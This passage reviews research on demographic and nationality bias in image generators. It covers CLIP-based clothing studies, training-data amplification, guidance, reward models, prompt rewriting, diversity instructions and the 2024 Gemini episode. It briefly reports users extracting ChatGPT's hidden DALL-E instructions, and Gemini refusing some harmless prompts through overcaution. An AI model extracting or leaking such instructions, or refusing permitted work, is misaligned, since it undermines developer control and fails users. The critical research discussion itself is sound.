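One test compared images of a person from a given country doing an activity with images of a person from the same country where the prompt named no activity. If the activity changes the clothes and scene, the CLIP similarity between the two sets should be low. The similarity averaged 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia and 0.74 for the other 13 countries, which ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. Most of the people in the Papua New Guinea images were shirtless and wore face paint.

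The 13 countries have 91 scores, one for each combination of country and type of activity, and 88 are higher than every score for the three richer countries. The exceptions are Colombians on a flight or playing sports and Hondurans hiking. The number of images behind each score is uncertain, since the main text gives 25 per prompt and the appendix gives two. Two images would make individual scores noisy, but noise would not produce such a clear separation between the two groups of countries.

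It is less certain that the scores measure clothes, because CLIP compares whole pictures, including backgrounds, faces, poses and lighting. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the measure with two pairs of images. The pair that differs only in background scores 0.91, and the pair that differs in both clothes and background scores 0.37. They give no pair that differs only in clothes, so the examples do not show how much clothes alone affect the score.

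The scores could also be higher if a model draws much the same face and village every time a prompt names Papua New Guinea, because the images will then resemble one another even when the clothes change. Jha and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were more alike for some nationalities than for others. Three sets of images made with different prompts had an average similarity of 0.97 for South Sudanese people and 0.78 for people from the United Kingdom. Ghosh and colleagues would have needed to report how similar two images from the same prompt are to separate the two effects. They did look through the pictures and found the same clothes recurring, including sombreros on Mexicans who were hiking, cooking and playing soccer.

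A low score does not guarantee accuracy either. Some of the British cooks wore tall chef's hats in their kitchens, which few people do at home. The model seems to have stereotyped cooking instead of the nationality.

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, took a more direct approach and labeled the clothes in images generated by DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts covered 206 nationalities and five activities. At least one person wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the 2,060 images. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia.

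These percentages can't be compared with a known real share, and in some countries they may not be far off. Many men in Saudi Arabia, for example, wear a robe to a coffee shop. Soccer and jogging provide better evidence, because few people anywhere jog in a robe or a suit. For these two activities, Alsudais also recorded clothes that would be impractical for the exercise. They appeared in 15.9% of the images, most often for the Middle East and North Africa.

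Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, did only slightly better than DALL-E 3 on traditional clothes (26% compared with 31%). It did no better on impractical sportswear (18% and 14%, a difference that could be due to chance).

Group pictures inflate the totals, because one person in a robe was enough for the label "traditional", and in the soccer images that person could be a spectator. Among images of one person working on a laptop, only 12% received that label. Each combination of country, activity and model also had just one image. When Alsudais generated ten more soccer images for one country that had received both labels, nine received both again. That suggests the results are fairly stable for the countries with the strongest pattern, but it does not test the others.

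OpenAI's rewriting of prompts may explain part of the pattern in DALL-E 3. The system put the word "traditional" into 88% of the rewritten prompts about cooking. For a Saudi couple, it specified traditional Saudi clothes as well as a traditional dish. But the word appeared in only 4% of the prompts about soccer, so it cannot explain most of the unsuitable clothes in the soccer images.

### Whether the user is asking for something recognizable

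A user who types "a Mexican person" rather than "a person" may want viewers to recognize the nationality, and someone in a plain T-shirt could come from anywhere. On this view, a model that adds a sombrero is following the request, because the sombrero identifies the person as Mexican just as a white coat identifies someone in a park as a doctor. Jha and colleagues partly agree, writing that not all of the attributes they studied are undesirable and that the right choice depends on what the images are for.

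Alsudais used CLIP, the similar model ALIGN, and the language model GPT-4.1 mini to score how well each image matched its prompt. When the prompt named the country, all three gave higher average scores to images with traditional clothes. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave them an average of 80.0 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for the rest. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored the images with traditional clothes slightly lower than the rest, but CLIP did not. Tuning an image model to raise such scores could therefore make it generate more robes and headdresses.

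This doesn't show that users want them. The comparison also mixes countries. Most of the traditional clothes appear in images of a few regions, and the programs may have scored images of those regions higher for other reasons, such as distinctive scenery.

The argument from recognizability fails when the model ignores what the user asked for. If someone requests an African man's mansion, a picture of a hut is a failure on any view. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that when prompts requested caps, Stable Diffusion put caps on Americans but feathered headdresses on Indigenous Americans.

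Recognizability also cannot explain the results for gender, since viewers can recognize an Iranian woman as Iranian. It cannot justify a marker that identifies the wrong group, either. In Iran, a turban and religious robes suggest a cleric, so a picture of an ordinary Iranian dressed that way may be misleading even if foreigners easily recognize the nationality.

The models also add visual markers of nationality much more for some countries than for others. Images with no country in the prompt already look American or at least Western, so Americans would need a marker more than anyone to show their nationality. Yet Stable Diffusion XL dressed Americans for whatever they were doing. Dehdashtian and colleagues observed that FLUX.1 added American flags to some pictures, so richer countries are not entirely exempt. But a flag in the background identifies the country without affecting what the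 person wears, and a street sign or a dish on the table could do the same for Egypt.

The argument is strongest for bare prompts such as "a Mexican person", which the OASIS and *ViSAGe* teams used to get their results on clothes. Even for these prompts, it supports showing a sombrero in some pictures but not in most. It is much weaker when the prompt adds an activity, because the activity suggests what the person would wear.

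Ghosh and colleagues propose letting the user decide. A tool given a prompt about Mexicans could explain that image models often add sombreros and ask whether the user wants them. This would resolve the ambiguity only for markers the developer had thought to list, and the question would bring up the stereotype with users who had not been thinking of it.

### Judgments by people from the countries shown

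Whether a picture is recognizable or insulting depends on the viewer. The annotators for *ViSAGe* all lived in the United States, so their labels reflect what US residents notice in pictures of 135 nationalities. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Qadri and colleagues worked with communities in South Asia and identified an "outsiders gaze" in generated images of the region.

In *Exposing Blindspots*, raters judged only images of their own country. The images had gone through up to five rounds of automated editing, each meant to make them represent that country better. The raters scored image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5, and the average of the two scores fell sharply for every country as the edits went on. A standard CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, stayed level or rose slightly over the same rounds, so it did not reflect the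 decline that raters saw.

Repeated editing may have caused part of the decline by damaging the images, since the score combines quality with culture. The raters were also judging attempts to correct an image, so the ratings do not measure how Kenyans or Koreans would judge a model's first answer to an ordinary prompt. A program that looked up each subject on Wikipedia and then asked a multimodal model questions about the picture agreed with the raters more closely than CLIP did. Given four versions of an image, it chose the same worst one as the raters 84% of the time and the same best one 74%.

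Being from a country does not qualify someone to judge every image of it. Ghosh and colleagues all grew up in India, and they interpreted the images of Indian castes and religions themselves. The models repeatedly showed people from northeast India in red clothes, but the researchers could not say whether this reflected traditional clothes in that region, because none of them had the background to know. Alsudais adds that even people who share a background are likely to disagree about how they want others to see them.

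Local developers may be better placed to avoid this pattern. Ghosh and colleagues show pictures of Indian men and women hiking, cooking and playing soccer without the exaggerated markers, all generated by Kalaido.ai, an image generator built in India. They published six examples and no counts, so it is too early to say whether the model avoids the pattern consistently.

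## Comparing outputs with training data

When a model draws too few women as engineers, it may be copying a skew in its training images or enlarging it. A developer could fix a copied skew by changing the images, but an enlarged skew also has some other cause. Researchers need access to the training images to tell which has happened. They have it for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of web images and their captions.

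### Captions that mention only the unusual

Seshadri and colleagues compared generated images with training images from LAION for 62 jobs. They generated 500 images for each job with each of four prompts, including "A photo of the face of a ..." and "A photo of a ... at work". For each job, they also randomly selected 500 LAION images whose captions named it. They used CLIP to label gender in both sets, so some of its errors should cancel out in the comparison.

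At first, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to enlarge the skew. Its outputs were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images.

But about 60% of the captions revealed the person's gender through a word, a pronoun or a name, while the prompts never did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions included the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

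This habit changes which images a model learns to associate with the word "mechanic" when the caption doesn't state gender. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images. Only 32% of the women had captions that didn't state gender, compared with 70% of the men, so women were about 9% of the mechanics with such captions. Given the prompt "mechanic" alone, a model that learned this pattern perfectly would draw women about half as often as they appear in the training images.

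Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect with engineers. Women were 25% of engineers in all the training images, but 10% in those whose captions omit gender. The outputs were also 10% women, so they were more skewed than the full set of training images but matched the subset. Their detailed results fit this example less closely. Women were 20.6% of engineers in the training images and at most 2.6% in Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs. Version 1.5 reached 10.6% with one prompt but stayed below 2% with the other three.

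Captions and prompts also differed in subject. Many captions with the word "president" were about the heads of companies or sports teams, while the model mostly drew heads of state. For each job, Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language program to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, for each choice of captions.

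| Training captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that do not state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The closest match removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4. The remaining amplification ranged from 1.1 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of a ..." to 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of a ...".

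In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, which eliminated any difference in wording. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average is misleadingly low because most of the captions stated a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small and is better evidence than the overall average that the model mostly reproduces what it learned.

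None of this makes the outputs accurate, because someone who asks for "a mechanic" usually isn't asking for a man, even if caption writers use the plain word mostly for men. Women were 23% of programmers in the training images and 22% in the American workforce, but at most 0.2% in the outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Captions that leave out gender could explain that drop by themselves only if nearly every female programmer's gender was stated. If captions stated gender for 30% of the men, as with mechanics, they would have to state it for more than 99% of the women.

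### What the correction leaves out

Seshadri and colleagues exclude jobs in which the majority gender changes between the training images and the outputs. With the prompt "A photo of the face of a ...", this removes 14 of the 62 jobs, including some with the largest changes. Women were 30% of surgeons in the training images but 83% in the outputs, while their share of supervisors fell from 65% to 18%. According to the published figures, women's share changed by an average of 30 percentage points in the excluded jobs, compared with 12 points in the rest.

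Including these jobs would raise the first average for that prompt only slightly, from 10.2 points to 10.8, because the formula doesn't account for which gender is in the majority. The finding that the model mostly copies its training data therefore applies to jobs that kept the same majority. How often captions mention gender can't explain the result for surgeons either. If captions mention gender more often for female surgeons, as they do for female mechanics, removing those captions would lower women's share of the training images and widen the gap with the outputs.

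The search for similar captions could also make the measured amplification too small. If the language program associates "mechanic" with men, it may rank captions about male mechanics as closer to the prompt, which would make the training sample more male. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the program can have such biases. However, the remaining captions still contain hints that the prompts lack, such as clothing, so some of the last 4.35 points may also come from differences in wording.

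### Tracing the skew through a whole dataset

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labeled nearly 200 million human figures in an earlier, smaller version of LAION. About 42% were men and 35% were women, and the gender of most of the rest was unclear. The paper then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and for each compared women's share of the training images with their share of 100 images from Stable Diffusion.

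A straight line through these pairs accounted for 64% of the variation in the outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% in those of version 1.4. Words that appear mostly with men in the training data usually produce images of men. The percentages measure how closely the pairs follow a line, not how much of the model's skew came from the training data. A line would still fit perfectly if the model had moved every word 50% further from an even split than it was in the training data.

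Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links, in which a word picks up a gender association from other words that often appear with it. Differences in when captions state gender could also account for some of it, because the researchers counted all captions that contained the word, whether or not they stated gender. Another possible source is that the two models learned from parts of LAION other than those the researchers examined, though the researchers expected the parts to be similar.

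The labels also show ethnic stereotypes in the data. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their overall share, and Black people 51% more often. Girrbach and colleagues tried to measure how much ethnic bias passes from the data to the models, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions came with images of people who were not white.

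### Training without captions

Researchers can rule out caption effects by training models on images alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with celebrity portraits in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. The shares of images with clear-cut traits, including being male, differed by only 0.71 percentage points on average between the portraits and the outputs. For traits that come in degrees, such as looking young, the shares differed by at least 3.25 points. Many faces are close to a classifier's cutoff for such traits, so slight changes in the images can change many labels.

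*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* reached a less reassuring conclusion with the same collection of portraits. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained models with different numbers of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract description. Women made up 58.3% of the portraits, 59.7% of the outputs from a model with two blocks and 71.2% of the outputs from one with six. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 59.2% women, so depth seems to matter more than size.

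Hakemi and colleagues argue that deeper models merge similar images into broader patterns, in which the majority dominates. This may be compatible with the small shifts that Zhang and colleagues found, because they widened their models instead of adding blocks. Both teams used simple collections of images, and neither tested jobs.

### How generation settings narrow the outputs

Most image generators also use *guidance*, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. An image generator starts from noise and removes it in steps. With guidance, it makes two predictions at each step, one using the prompt and one ignoring it, and exaggerates the difference between them:

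guided prediction = prediction with prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

A larger *w* makes the outputs more typical of the prompt and less varied. In theory, guidance weights each image by the ratio of its probability with the prompt to its probability without it, raised to the power *w*. Bordalo and colleagues' model of human stereotypes has the same form, with θ as the exponent, so guidance should exaggerate differences between jobs in a similar way. In practice, guidance only approximates this rule, because the model applies it separately at every step.

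In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested how guidance affects models trained on deliberately skewed data. One set of training images contained handwritten digits with matching background colors. In another, nearly all the young faces were women and nearly all the old ones were men. Raising the guidance increased the skew in the outputs. The same model could produce outputs that were less skewed than its training data at low settings and more skewed at high ones.

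Increasing the number of steps also raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7% when Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The skew kept growing well after image quality stopped improving. They did not test guidance with this prompt. They also did not estimate the gender mix in LAION, so this result can't show whether the model copied or enlarged the skew in its training data. It does show that an audit's results depend on the model's settings, so two auditors could get different results from the same model and prompt.

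Dehdashtian and colleagues examined when stereotyped traits appear during generation. At each step, they compared the change the model was making with the direction in which a prompt naming the trait would push the image. In one FLUX.1 image of an Iranian person, signs of age and a beard formed within the first three steps, and gender emerged at step seven. These traits barely changed after step 20. On average over 100 images, Stable Diffusion 3 also added traits such as turbans early.

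They also projected how the final image would look if the model kept going in the direction of its first step. For "Iranian person", the projection showed a turban and a beard, even when the finished image had neither. Dehdashtian and colleagues take this as evidence of a built-in predisposition. But the first step points toward the average of the images the model associates with a prompt, so the projection mainly confirms that turbans and beards are common among those images. The timing doesn't show where the association came from either, since image generators generally settle the overall shape of a picture before its details. The timing is more useful for correcting the problem, because a correction that starts after step 20 would probably come too late.

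### Training on people's preferences

Developers often train a model further after it has learned from captioned images. Many use a *reward model*, a program that scores images and usually learns from people's choices between pictures. The extra training can introduce a skew that was not in the original training data.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced how bias passes from human preference data to a video generator. They compared the generator's videos of 42 activities, such as baking and cleaning, before and after training it with different reward models. Two widely used datasets of human preferences favored images of white people and also had a gender bias. Reward models trained on these datasets strengthened both preferences, and the generator's gender mix then shifted toward what its reward model favored. Because each comparison starts from the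 same generator, it identifies the effect of the later training without a search of the original data.

For still images, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, kept the generators fixed and used reward models to adjust the starting noise. They began with images of people from particular groups, using prompts that named no group. With two of the reward models, HPS and ImageReward, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white after the adjustment. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the images of women also became images of men. These figures come from adjusting individual images, so they do not predict how much a generator would change if a developer trained it with the same scores.

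The reward models also tended to score an image of a worker higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job in the American workforce. Even if such scores reflected the workforce accurately, always choosing the highest-scoring image could make nearly everyone shown in a job the same gender.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models also tended to prefer attractive faces. The preference did not appear in CLIP, which many of the reward models are built on, so the researchers suggest that it comes from training on human choices.

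### Models with closed training data

Researchers can't repeat the LAION comparison for most commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training images. An outside auditor can show that such a model depicts a smaller share of women than the workforce has, but not whether its training images had the same shortfall. Even Stable Diffusion is only partly open. It uses CLIP to interpret prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues note that CLIP's training data is not public, so they could not separate its effect from LAION's.

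Uneven mentions of gender in captions may also matter less in newer models, because some developers now train on captions written by other models instead of text from the web. *i1* (2026), a fully open recipe for building an image generator, uses a multimodal model to write several captions for each image. If that model mentioned gender equally often for male and female mechanics, the images captioned only "mechanic" would show men no more often than all the images of mechanics do. But the model could also add its own stereotypes to the captions. Because the recipe is open, researchers can check the captions' effect by counting how often they mention gender for each group and comparing the images whose captions don't mention it with the generator's outputs.

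## Systems that diversify their outputs

ChatGPT and Gemini can refuse a request for an image, rewrite the prompt or add demographic terms before passing it to the image model, or block the finished picture. An audit measures the combined effect of these steps, so a company can change the result without retraining the model.

OpenAI added a step of this kind to DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the step applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population, not that of firefighters. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

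Safety measures with other aims can also change who appears in a model's images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women. One reason is that women were over-represented among the sexual images that the filters removed.

### A request for a CEO

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI made the adjustment in the text of the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT expands a vague request into a detailed one, and that the company tuned this rewriting to specify more diverse people. Users soon got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions, and the programmer Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, published long extracts. Under those instructions, a request for "a photo of a CEO" would have gone through these steps:

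1. ChatGPT checks whether it should refuse. This request breaks no rule.
2. ChatGPT writes four captions, its default number. It has to state each person's descent and gender, and it must not give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race.
3. DALL-E 3 receives only the captions, which might begin "Photo of a South Asian woman, a CEO" or "Photo of a white man, a CEO". It draws one picture for each.
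4. Another program checks the pictures and can block them.

Suppose DALL-E 3 would draw 95% of CEOs as men from the original request, but follows a stated gender 98% of the time. If half of ChatGPT's captions specify a woman, about half the pictures will show women. An auditor who counts them is measuring how ChatGPT wrote the captions rather than the image model's own skew.

ChatGPT writes the captions for the four pictures together and tries to make them differ, so it might produce two men and two women every time. The usual margin of error assumes that the pictures are independent, so it doesn't apply here. An auditor who requested one picture per conversation could get quite a different total.

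The instructions may not have worked consistently. Leppälampi and colleagues audited DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and still got almost no women in the images of gender-balanced jobs. OpenAI may have changed the instructions by then, or ChatGPT may not have followed them.

OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* explains that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt developers sent to DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface, and that they could not turn this off. The system returned the new text in a field that Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* calls "revised_prompt". An auditor can use this field to separate the rewriter's effect from the image model's. Revised prompts that specify a gender show what the rewriter added, and pictures from revised prompts that don't specify one show the image model's default.

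OpenAI illustrates some of the side effects of rewriting prompts. For a request about tiny potato kings, the rewritten prompt added a Filipino man and a white woman to the crowd of potatoes. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park also changed the blurred background. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity.

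OpenAI also scored several versions of the rewriter on how well they followed its guidelines. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1. The company released the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex. It notes that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

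### What developers report about their own tests

OpenAI has published two accounts of DALL-E 3 that seem to conflict. According to the 2023 system card, the people it generates by default tend to look white, female and young. In the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), 86% of the individuals DALL-E 3 generates are men. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The 2023 description relied partly on images requested by early users, some of whom presumably asked for women. The 2025 test used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", which don't specify gender.

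The addendum compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times. The table gives results, in percent, for prompts that describe one person.

| Result | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86 | 79 |
| White | 90 | 67 |
| Black | 0 | 19 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 |
| Light skin | 90 | 59 |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35 | 46 |
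| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52 | 85 |

The newer model still gave all 20 people the same gender for 54% of the prompts. If a model drew nurses at their real rate of 87% women, a set of 20 would include at least one man 94% of the time. So for most prompts, the model's gender split was probably more lopsided than the real one in nursing.

Racial variety increased much more, and OpenAI's entropy score for race nearly tripled. The share of East Asian people still fell from 7% to 2%, although about a fifth of the world's population lives in East Asia. The score could rise despite this because entropy does not depend on which groups gain.

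OpenAI says no single balance is correct, but plans to measure progress by entropy and by the share of prompts with mixed results. Both measures improve as the outputs approach equal shares. The addendum doesn't list the prompts, so readers can't compare the 79% with labor statistics. A set of mainly prompts for construction workers should produce mostly men, unlike a prompt such as "a happy person".

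OpenAI also tested prompts for which it expected no variation, such as "the founding fathers". The people had the expected traits in 92% of DALL-E 3's images and 97% of GPT-4o's. If a user specifies other traits, the company wants the model to follow the request even when the result is historically inaccurate.

More recent documents contain less about who appears in the pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how well the company blocks sexual, violent and other forbidden images, but neither includes a test of demographic representation. Google DeepMind states that it evaluates Gemini 3 Pro Image for "representation", but gives no figures in that statement. Outside audits, such as Dai and colleagues' test of GPT Image 2, provide some of the missing information.

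### Gemini in February 2024

Google's attempt to diversify Gemini's images failed publicly in February 2024, when users found that the model drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. The case prompted the study *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, and its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post on February 23. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should follow the request when a user specifies a Black teacher or a white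 veterinarian, or asks for people in a particular historical setting.

If a product draws one group on request but refuses to draw another, a count of the finished pictures won't show the difference. An auditor therefore has to report refusals for each prompt alongside the images.

Google began restoring the ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, initially for paying users. It cited technical improvements, better test sets and more adversarial testing. It continued to exclude photorealistic images of identifiable people and pictures of children. Its account did not describe the original tuning or the repair in enough detail for outsiders to check either.

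*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) described some such corrections that still failed to produce diverse people and others that added diversity where it was inappropriate. The paper left open whether changing prompts could be enough or whether developers would have to change the training data.

### How diversity instructions affect historical accuracy

The public learned of Gemini's failures from individual pictures. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a test that measures how often such errors occur. It has 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders took part and which were in the majority. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

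The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without instructions to diversify. One instruction asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and the other suggested that anyone could have had the role, whatever their gender or race. They then labeled the faces with FairFace.

One measure of accuracy is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. DALL-E 3's accuracy was 64.9% without an instruction and about 56.5% with either instruction. Stable Diffusion's fell less, from 63.7% to between 58.6% and 60.8%. Even without an instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures contained about 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record, and an instruction raised that excess to about two.

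The paper's introduction gives a more dramatic result, a 182% increase in the divergence from real diversity, which is the average of four percentage increases for DALL-E 3. The two for race are 50% and 63%. The two for gender exceed 300%, mainly because the starting value was small. One set of gender results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, probably because of a copying error. The other instruction produced similar gender results, so the direction of the finding does not depend on the duplicated set.

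FairFace's mistakes may explain some of the low accuracy even without an instruction. In a picture of ten white men, one misclassified face can add a racial group. Comparing the same model with and without the instruction removes part of this problem, but not all of it if the instruction also adds faces or makes them harder to classify.

The instructions made DALL-E 3's pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of the cases. By this measure, accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases but not in the rest.

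Wan and colleagues then kept the diversity instruction but had a language model look up who took part in the event and add the facts to the prompt. Accuracy for race rose to about 69%, above the level without any instruction. When the language model was asked to think step by step without the facts, accuracy reached only 63% to 65%. The test somewhat favors the lookup method, which searches Wikipedia the same way the researchers did to create the labels. The result still shows that a rewriter can do better if it checks the subject before adding diversity.

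### The same instruction in five models

For ordinary jobs, an instruction to diversify can replace one skew with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* compared neutral prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for diversity. The table shows the percentage of women with each type of prompt for three of the paper's five jobs.

| Model | CEOs | Software engineers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 30 → 29 |
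| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 40 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 100 → 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Grok-2 went from generating no female software engineers to generating only female ones. Both results have an entropy of zero and are equally far from parity. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo produced more of a mix of men and women for the same job. Language models can also overshoot parity. Gemini's written profiles of engineers, for example, mostly described women.

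The instruction to diversify mainly added women. Even with it, three of the five models drew every nurse as a woman, and only Imagen 4 clearly added men. Four of the five drew every teacher as a woman. These models seem to have added groups that people usually describe as underrepresented, regardless of the mix in that job.

Race also changed completely in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's images of CEOs. All the CEOs were white before the instruction, and afterwards half were Asian and half were Black. These shares exclude anyone whom the annotators placed in another group, such as Latino people.

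Each figure comes from at most ten images. Chance cannot plausibly explain a change from 0% to 100%, but it could explain the fall in FLUX.1-dev's share of female CEOs. The study shows that one instruction can have very different effects, but it does not establish how large the effect will be for a given model.

### When facts and variety conflict

Huang and colleagues tested whether models can give accurate facts and still treat individuals evenly. They collected 19 US statistics that differ by gender or race. Six are economic (such as unemployment and homeownership), five are social (such as voter turnout and crime), and eight concern health (such as life expectancy and diabetes).

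For each statistic, the researchers asked factual questions about which group has the highest or lowest rate. They also wrote open-ended scenarios about individuals, such as one in which a security guard has to decide which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. They assigned the four people's names, ages, genders and races at random, so an even-handed model should not favor any group. Some versions added a possible source of bias, such as the real statistic, a news report about a member of one group or an identity for the model to adopt.

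Image generators received simpler prompts, such as a factual request for a portrait of a person representing the highest unemployment rate, or an open-ended request for someone likely to shoplift in a supermarket.

The researchers scored factual accuracy as the share of correct answers. Their fairness score combines two measures, each between 0 and 1:

- *E* is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. It is 1 when the model chooses every group equally often.
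- *K* compares the answers to the "highest" and "lowest" questions about a statistic. It is 1 when the mix of groups is the same for both.

fairness = *E* + *K* − *E* × *K*.

This formula gives a perfect score if either measure is perfect. A generator that drew a white man for every prompt would have an *E* of 0 and a *K* of 1, so its fairness would be 1. Huang and colleagues defend this score by arguing that such a model does not treat the groups differently from one question to the next. But the model would be extremely skewed by the standards of most audits of image generators, so entropy alone is more useful than the formula.

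GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about gender correctly and 55% of those about race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Its average fairness score on the scenarios was 97%. A model can score this high and still have some bias, since one that chose men 60% of the time would have an entropy of 0.97. When the prompt included the statistic for the highest group, GPT-4o chose someone of the matching gender 66% of the time and someone of the matching race 50% of the time, compared with 50% and 25% by chance.

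The four image generators did little better than chance on the factual prompts. DALL-E 3 did best, with 58% for gender and 30% for race. The low scores may be due more to the odd task than to a lack of factual knowledge in the models, because a portrait is a poor way to answer a question about unemployment. FairFace also mislabeled race in about a fifth of a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

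They also prove that accuracy limits entropy. Suppose that a question has *k* possible answers and a model gives the correct one with frequency *a*. Its answers are most varied when it spreads the remaining 1 − *a* equally over the *k* − 1 wrong answers. The highest possible value of *E* is then

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With two possible answers, the limit is 1 at 50% accuracy, 0.47 at 90%, and 0 at 100%, because a model that always gives the right answer cannot vary its answers.

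The proof is sound, but it applies only when both scores describe answers to the same question. It does not prevent a model from being accurate about unemployment and also varying its choices among four strangers. GPT-4o scores well on both for gender. Similarly, a model can correctly state that women hold 22% of programming jobs and then draw programmers of both genders.

The proof also assumes that only one group is the correct answer, but for most jobs the accurate result is a mix. A set of programmers with 22% women matches the workforce and has an entropy of 0.76, so making an all-male set more accurate would also make it more varied. Accuracy and variety would conflict only if a developer wanted more than 22% women.

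Whether facts and variety conflict therefore depends on the request:

- **A historical group.** The signers of the US Declaration of Independence were all white men. Someone who asks for a picture of them wants those people, and any added diversity is an error. Other historical groups were mixed, so the system has to look up who took part instead of making everyone white.
- **A statistical illustration.** If a teacher asks for 100 figures showing the gender mix of American nurses, 87 should be women. Drawing 100 women would be wrong, and so would drawing 50. A rewriter that diversifies the figures would spoil the illustration.
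- **An unspecified worker.** A picture of a female CEO contradicts no fact, and neither does a picture of a male one. A rewriter can therefore vary the gender without making an error, although the right overall mix still depends on the chosen reference.

According to Google, Gemini treated some requests about history as if they were about unspecified people. Banning all diversification would avoid that error, but it would also leave the model's default depictions of CEOs and programmers unchanged.

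### US federal rules

The dispute over such systems reached federal policy on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as such an ideology and cites as an example a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

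The order covers only what agencies buy. It defines language models as systems that produce natural-language responses, so it is less clear how the order applies to a separate image generator.

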